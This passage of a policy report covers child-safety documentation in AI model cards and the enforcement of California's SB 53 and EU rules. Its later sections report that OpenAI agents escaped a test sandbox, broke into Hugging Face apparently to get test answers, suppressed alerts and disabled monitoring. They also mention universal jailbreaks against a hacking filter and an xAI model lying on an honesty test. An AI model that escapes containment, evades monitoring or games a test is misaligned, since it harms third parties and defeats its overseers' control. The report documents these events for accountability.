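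A company that gave a vague answer may still have published documentation. Elsewhere in their report, Portnoff and Simpson refer readers to the system card for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for the accuracy of a classifier that predicts whether a picture shows a minor. OpenAI had therefore documented at least one child-safety measure but did not mention this when asked about documentation.

The existing reports cover each company's models together instead of documenting each one separately. Stability AI reports on its video, image, 3D and audio models in a single document for the year. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, the company had promised such reports annually from 2025. Runway, which is not among the eleven, describes its filters and bans for the company as a whole in *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Reports like these can explain a company's usual practice,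 but a host deciding whether to list a particular model needs to know what the developer did with that model.

### A completed form without the tests

Metaphysic, which makes video models for film studios, followed Thorn's plan most closely. By July 2024 it had added child-safety information to its model cards. But Portnoff (2024), in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, noted that the company had no consistent red teaming for child safety and intended to start in early 2025. By January 2025 it had run two exercises, but in the annual report Metaphysic said red teaming was still not part of its process. Thorn noted in the same report that the company did not assess its models' ability to produce CSAM before hosting them.

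Metaphysic said all its models had cards with the information on Thorn's list, which includes red teaming and a safety assessment. After a year, however, it was still not doing either consistently for child safety. This is partly excusable because its staff review all training data and outputs, and nobody outside the company can use its models. Still, this is the closest thing to a field trial of the list's questions, and they had not been enough to make the company adopt the tests.

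Anthropic's answers show a similar gap between having a child-safety section and doing the work it might describe. In the year it added child safety to its model cards, Anthropic was still setting up a system to compare its training data with lists of known abuse images. It had begun using a general adult-content filter on pictures collected from the web, though Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, warns that such filters can miss signals specific to CSAM. The risk was lower for Anthropic than for an image company because its models did not produce pictures. But a reader who saw only that the card had a child-safety section could have assumed that the data checks were finished.

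Mistral delayed its section because it wanted to match the EU's rules. This would save it from writing two versions, but the delay is harder to defend because the promise was supposed to commit companies before the law did. Mistral also offered its users image generation through Black Forest Labs without confirming what that company did to prevent its models from producing CSAM. Mistral could have learned this from a good child-safety section by Black Forest Labs.

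### Civitai's reasons

Whether Civitai kept this promise matters more than it does for most companies, because Thorn's plan relies on hosts such as Civitai to refuse dangerous models. Portnoff rated Civitai's progress on the promise "not started" in July 2024. Thorn (2025) still listed the missing information among Civitai's unfinished work in January 2025, and the annual report found that Civitai had not added the section.

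Civitai could add child-safety questions to the "details" section that developers already fill in before they upload a model. It told Thorn that it was considering making developers confirm that they had cleaned their training data, and that it might use their answers when deciding whether to host a model. But it had not settled on a format. It wanted one that fitted its moderation policies and did not inconvenience honest users, and it worried that offenders might use the answers to find models without proper safeguards.

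A year seems long enough to solve the first two problems. The third is more serious because if a developer states publicly that its training data mixed pornography with pictures of children and that the model has no filter, an offender learns which model to download.

Civitai could avoid this by collecting the answers without displaying them. Its staff would still know enough to refuse a model, but outsiders could not check what the developer had said. If an honest answer would help offenders choose a model, Civitai should probably not offer that model for download.

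### What removal after upload can do

Civitai mostly relies on finding harmful models after they are on the site. Between joining the initiative and the annual report, it removed 282 models after discovering that they could produce CSAM or other material that sexually exploits children. It restored 15 of them after developers or the site added mitigations.

The 282 removals show that Civitai does act, and the 15 returns show that a model's abilities can sometimes be reduced without abandoning the model. But all 282 models were available on the platform before they were removed, so people may have saved copies. Judging the harm done by the delay would require knowing how long each model was available and how many people downloaded it.

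Removing a model can also require someone to generate prohibited content first, which nobody should have to do. Civitai asks users who report a model to show that the model itself generated the offending content, and those images may be illegal to possess. A developer can say whether its training data contained pornography and pictures of children without anyone generating an image.

Civitai uses automated tools to look for signs of minors in a model's name, tags and sample pictures, and it blocks new uploads of models it has already identified as harmful. In October 2024 it reported preventing more than 400 attempts to upload models optimised for producing CSAM. These measures work best against models that are already known or whose listings reveal their purpose. A general model with harmless sample pictures could pass all these checks and still produce abuse images on request.

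According to the annual report, Civitai was not testing new models for that ability before hosting them. Civitai admitted that, without formal stress tests, it might be slow to detect harmful models. It had researched an automated test that would run each model on set prompts and use a detector to check the pictures. It lacked the hardware to do this for the whole site but expected to launch a trial version later in 2025. Thorn's review of the year listed model hosts among the "untapped chokepoints" because they did not consistently evaluate uploaded models before hosting them.

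Once someone downloads a model from Civitai, the company can no longer see how they use it. On the models it runs on its own servers, Civitai detected 338,292 prompts seeking sexually exploitative material of children, and it found and reported 191 AI-generated abuse images. It can also add "semi-permeable membranes" to these models, small components that suppress a chosen concept. It had extended this protection to only one series of downloadable models and was testing it on others based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator that Runway had withdrawn. Invoke reported 3,302 prohibited prompts on its hosted service but had no figures for its open-source software, because it cannot see what people do with it.

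### Child safety in the cards of 2026

Thorn planned to publish further reports each year for the companies that chose to take part. Its first annual report came out in October 2025, six months after the period it covered ended, so a second on the same schedule would have been due in October 2026. In late May 2026, Thorn's page of progress reports listed only the first, and no second report seems to have followed. The companies' own cards are now better evidence of whether they have kept the promise.

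Anthropic has continued to include the child safety section. One of its system cards, online by March 2026, has about two pages on the subject, the same as the June and September cards.

In the June card, Anthropic said that changing the model's standing instructions in its own chat product had largely dealt with the weaknesses it reported on child safety and self-harm. It planned to address the causes when training later models. Businesses that build their own products on Claude write their own instructions, so they would not automatically get that fix.

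Anthropic has also merged its tests for child grooming and for the sexualisation of children into one, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the appendix to the Claude Mythos Preview card. A single score might not show that a model had got better at refusing to write sexual stories about children but worse at refusing to write messages an adult could use to win a child's trust.

Image models pose the more direct danger because their output can itself be CSAM. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 8, 2026) covers two closed image models, Sunburst and Flare. It mentions minors twice. OpenAI says it uses classifiers to "help prevent or reduce" the use of sexual content involving minors in its training data, and that it runs several sets of tests for "higher-risk categories around minors". The card gives no results for those tests.

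The closest results in the card are for sexual content in general. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce prohibited pictures and tested them with all its safeguards on. First, a language model checks each request and refuses some. A second model then examines the text and any uploaded picture, and checks the finished image before the user sees it.

| Model | Sexual prompts that led to a safe picture | Unsafe picture blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
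|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0, the previous version | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

These percentages all fit a set of 193 prompts. If so, the last column represents one, two and four pictures. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown is statistically significant. A more basic problem for child safety is that the results do not separate adults from children, so a reader cannot tell whether a picture that got through showed a child, or how many of the prompts asked for one.

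OpenAI does state thresholds in the card, but for other dangers. It tested the image models for dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking by asking them to write their reasoning and answers to test questions inside a picture, then grading the answers. Neither model reached the "High" threshold in either subject, but OpenAI applied extra biological safeguards anyway. Its safety framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Sexual images of children are a far more obvious risk of an image generator, but the card includes no threshold for them that would have delayed the launch.

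OpenAI may have such a rule internally, and it answers some of Thorn's other questions well. The card explains the filters in detail and says that pictures carry an invisible watermark and a provenance label in the file. But it gives no result for minors and no limit to compare one with, so an outsider cannot tell how close the models came to failing.

Google DeepMind makes a stronger statement about the role of its tests. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the card for an image model released in February 2026, it writes that evaluations and red teaming helped to improve the model and "inform decision-making". OpenAI does not say this in the Images 2.5 card.

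### Grok and the companies that did not sign

In early 2026, users of the social network X had xAI's chatbot Grok turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised pictures. xAI did not break the 2024 promise, because it was not one of the eleven companies that promised Thorn a child-safety section.

The case better shows that a voluntary commitment can do little about a company that doesn't sign it. Thorn could publish an itemized list of what Civitai had failed to do because Civitai had signed the commitment and agreed to be compared against it. Thorn had no similar list for xAI, which had not signed.

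xAI's later documents don't suggest that the scandal made the company much more forthcoming. The card for Grok 4.5, published in July 2026, has less than a page on child safety, and the AI Accountability Lab found in August that the company's training-data summary still did not mention CSAM in its section on illegal content.

### OpenAI's card for a detector

The most informative child-safety card of 2026 describes a classifier that estimates whether an image is CSAM but cannot generate images. OpenAI (2026) published the card on November 16 and released the classifier the same day, as part of the measures in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Approved organisations can use it free of charge.

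Classifiers are meant to catch new abuse images, which platforms cannot match to the digital fingerprints of known images. OpenAI trained and tested this classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of such material. The classifier also indicates whether an image may be AI-generated.

OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images for human review than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Among early users, reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, and invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

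The card also shows a racial gap in detecting abuse images. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images resemble those on real platforms, Black children would be less likely to be found and helped.

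OpenAI also reported weaker results for the youngest children, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes Coop, a free tool that platforms use to review and report suspected abuse, and calls OpenAI's model card the first published for a CSAM classifier. ROOST had worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to Coop, so it had an interest in the launch going well. Camille François of ROOST and Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card proposal, are both co-writers with Rodriguez. They have good reasons to welcome the card but are not neutral judges of it.

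Publication is particularly valuable here because most customers could not have found the problem themselves. Measuring how often a classifier misses abuse images requires a large collection of them, which is a crime to possess in most countries. OpenAI could measure it because NCMEC gave it controlled access to material from past cases. A platform that knows about the weakness can lower the score at which it sends an image to a human reviewer, or rely less on the classifier alone.

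Lowering the score also causes more harmless images to be flagged, a drawback OpenAI discusses in the card. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand. In a test set that is half abuse images, nearly every flag will be correct. On a platform where one image in 10,000 shows abuse, a million uploads would produce 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. A platform that saw only the test result could badly underestimate how many reviewers it needed.

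The card also provides a point of comparison for other developers' classifiers. Competing developers do not publish cards, so nobody can tell whether their tools treat Black children better or worse. A classifier trained on the UK's police database of abuse images, for instance, might have different weaknesses. Rodriguez and colleagues say that transparency has helped to reduce racial bias in other kinds of image recognition, and they expect OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. Coop displays a model card for every outside tool it includes, even when the fields are empty, which puts some pressure on other developers to publish the information.

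OpenAI's decision to launch the classifier despite the 61.3% figure was probably reasonable, since withholding it would not have helped the children it misses and would have left some platforms with no classifier. The same argument would not excuse an image generator, because its failures create more abuse rather than leaving existing abuse undiscovered. Frank figures about a detector help safety teams use it properly, but a frank account of a downloadable generator's weaknesses may also help offenders, as Civitai feared.

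The card does not fulfil the 2024 promise for OpenAI's image generators, but the classifier could help developers test their own generators. Thorn suggests scoring a generator's pictures without anyone seeing them, which requires a classifier that works on AI-generated images. OpenAI reports results for such images separately. Developers would also need to account for the classifier's weaknesses. If the racial gap holds for generated pictures, a generator that produced abuse images of Black children would look safer in the test than it was.

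## Are the documentation laws enforced?

Thorn can publish a list of what a company has failed to do, but it cannot fine anyone. California has been able to fine large frontier developers since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August. The third view, that published documents make companies answerable, holds only if regulators use these powers, because otherwise a company loses little by publishing a false report or none at all.

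### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of California's SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI launched in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" in cybersecurity, according to the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated February 5. Under OpenAI's safety framework, that rating is for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was not certain that the model could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, and it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex.

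Users might misuse a model this good at hacking, or the model itself might misbehave, for example by deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required frequent users of its riskier hacking abilities to prove their identity. It had done less about misbehaviour. It had monitored its own staff's use of its coding models for five months, but not in real time. OpenAI wrote in the card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on the risks of internal use.

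The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the card with the framework. It argued that the framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had released its model without them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so if the group is right, OpenAI broke the law.

OpenAI had already answered this in a note in the card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

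The dispute is about what the rule meant and, if OpenAI's reading is right, whether the model could work alone for long enough. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The card contains evidence on both sides. The US government's testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested better "long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it.

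OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two judgments. It could not tell whether the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed the model did. It could not measure long-range autonomy well either, but there it relied on the lack of evidence and did not apply the extra safeguards. This may have been reasonable, but it was also the more convenient choice.

Several outsiders rejected OpenAI's reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the launch, which SB 53 would have let it do.

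The card made the complaint possible by disclosing weak internal monitoring that outsiders would probably not have known about otherwise. But OpenAI also used the card to say what its rule had always meant, on the day the rule first mattered. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account of the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships.

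California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have pursued the GPT-5.3-Codex matter afterward. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not seem to have announced any action over the model since. The office has investigated and sued OpenAI, but over a different event.

OpenAI also documented problems that did not stop the launch. Testers it hired looked for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a safeguard on every request in a test set, and found six that worked fully against the program that screens hacking requests. OpenAI wrote that these were "not blocking" and that it would fix them. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI argued that other safeguards would still catch people who used such prompts. Its safety advisory group used an internal report,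 longer than the public card, to decide that the protections were sufficient. A checkpoint should use documentation this way, but OpenAI wrote the report, judged it and decided which findings could block the launch.

### Frameworks that are hard to break

A company can avoid such disputes by promising less. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. The framework defined levels of risk but, according to Gallagher, attached no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it treated as voluntary. If Gallagher is right, Anthropic could abandon one of those commitments without breaching the framework that California enforces.

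The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and Anthropic may have had an ordinary legal reason for separating the documents, since a company will set itself fewer goals if every goal becomes a legal duty. But the separation has the same effect on enforcement whatever the reason for it.

Precise rules make a breach easier to see. The safety policy that xAI broke in 2025 barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. Grok Code Fast 1, released a week after the policy, had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but nobody could dispute the score.

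Gallagher proposes that an independent body write the standards, as one does for company accounts in the United States. The policy writer Dean Ball sees SB 53's lack of detail as a strength, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define good tests. Both could be right, because even if lawmakers are badly placed to write the thresholds, it does not follow that each company should write its own.

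### A break-in that the law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

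OpenAI did not have to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face to California. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily, after Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had got in.

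The transparency report would not have helped either, because it is due only at deployment and at least one of the models involved had not been released. The state receives summaries of internal risks, but they are confidential.

OpenAI had warned of this kind of risk five months earlier, in the GPT-5.3-Codex card. It wrote that a model with High hacking ability could be dangerous inside the company before any customer used it, and that the company's internal monitoring was not yet good enough. The safeguards the Midas Project said were missing were meant for that danger, so its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was about more than wording. Those safeguards might not have prevented the break-in, because the July models were newer and were running in a hacking test, while the monitoring described in February covered staff who were using Codex for ordinary work.

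### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, such as a model breaching another company's security and accessing its confidential information, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, which it had not supported until Governor Newsom signed it.

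*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura argued that the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. Kimura's objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to large developers, as most of SB 53 does. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

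The request would close a gap, because a safety document due at launch comes too late if the model does harm during testing. But it would not change who sets the thresholds. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could act in time.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta's office opened an investigation into the break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. When it announced the subpoena, the office said it was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry was complying with California laws (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). The office sued on November 16.

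The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws in its caption: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law that lets the state act against a public nuisance. Bonta opens by alleging that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

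This supports the third view of documentation, though not quite in the way SB 53's supporters imagined. The state could check the company's conduct against its published safety claims, but a state could have brought a deception case before SB 53 existed. A breach of SB 53 might also count as an "unlawful" practice under the older law.

Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures as evidence. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta cites the company's October report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have published less.

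But publishing less also creates legal risk. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If disclosure is voluntary, the most open company may give its opponents the most evidence. Requiring every large developer to disclose would reduce that disadvantage.

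OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on how a court counts violations, and it would take 400 such penalties to equal one maximum fine under SB 53. The other remedies could matter more. Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An order about how OpenAI must test its models would apply before future launches, unlike a fine for an old document.

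Four days before the state sued, several advocacy groups filed a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses the companies of building systems they cannot control. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a court to halt further development, a more drastic remedy than the state sought. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so private groups have to use other laws.

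These groups, too, rely on what the companies have published. They quote a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and a warning to investors in which Anthropic said insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. But a company that admits a danger has not necessarily broken the law, and a judge may hesitate to stop an industry because of its own warnings. This is the only one of these cases that directly seeks to stop new models, and it would need a far bolder ruling than Bonta's case would.

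### Whether a state can compel disclosure

A company can also challenge a disclosure requirement in court. On December 29, 2025, xAI asked a federal court to block another California law, AB 2013, days before it was due to take effect. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that its datasets are valuable because competitors do not know what is in them.

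The case matters for child safety because the data questions on Thorn's list are the easiest for a developer to answer before launch. If courts accept that a dataset's contents are a trade secret, a state could find it hard to require public answers, though it might still require developers to answer to a regulator or auditor in confidence. A developer could also state that it had checked its data for abuse material without naming its sources, which would reveal little to a competitor.

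A victory for xAI against AB 2013 would not necessarily undermine SB 53, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. SB 53 is more vulnerable to the compelled-speech argument from *X Corp. v. Bonta*. That argument is weaker against AB 2013 because where data came from is a matter of fact, which may be why xAI emphasizes trade secrets so heavily in its case.

xAI has meanwhile published a training-data summary for Grok under European law. This weakens the suggestion that any disclosure would destroy its business, although the European summary may be less detailed than what California wants.

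### The European Commission

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to use its powers over providers of general-purpose models, from demanding documents to ordering a recall. It can fine a provider for giving misleading information as well as for breaking the Act's other rules. If the Commission doubted OpenAI's reading of the company's framework, it could therefore demand the reasoning instead of relying on a note in a public card.

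The Commission does not seem to have fined a model developer in the first four months of enforcement. It is too early to conclude that it won't, because a company must first have a chance to answer the case against it. A better early sign would be whether developers publish the 20 training-data summaries that the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin counted as missing when enforcement began. Anyone can check whether a summary exists, and the Commission needs no expertise in biology or hacking to ask for one. If the summaries are still missing in a year, developers will have little reason to worry about subtler faults in their safety reports.

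European enforcement may also be less visible than Californian enforcement. The AI Office can privately ask a company to correct a report, and a company may change a model to avoid a formal case.

### How quickly the law can act

The break-in led OpenAI to stop one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned run of that training was still on hold. OpenAI made this choice after its models had attacked another company. No regulator ordered it, though the prospect of an investigation may have made the choice easier.

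Legal action takes much longer than releasing a new model. The Midas Project complained within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, but OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 a month later, before any investigation could reasonably have finished. A penalty for the older model's documentation would now serve mainly to deter violations with later models, and SB 53's fines are too small to deter much. A court order, a European recall or the loss of customers' trust would be a stronger deterrent.

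California's suit was quick by legal standards, coming four months after the break-in. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 the next day.
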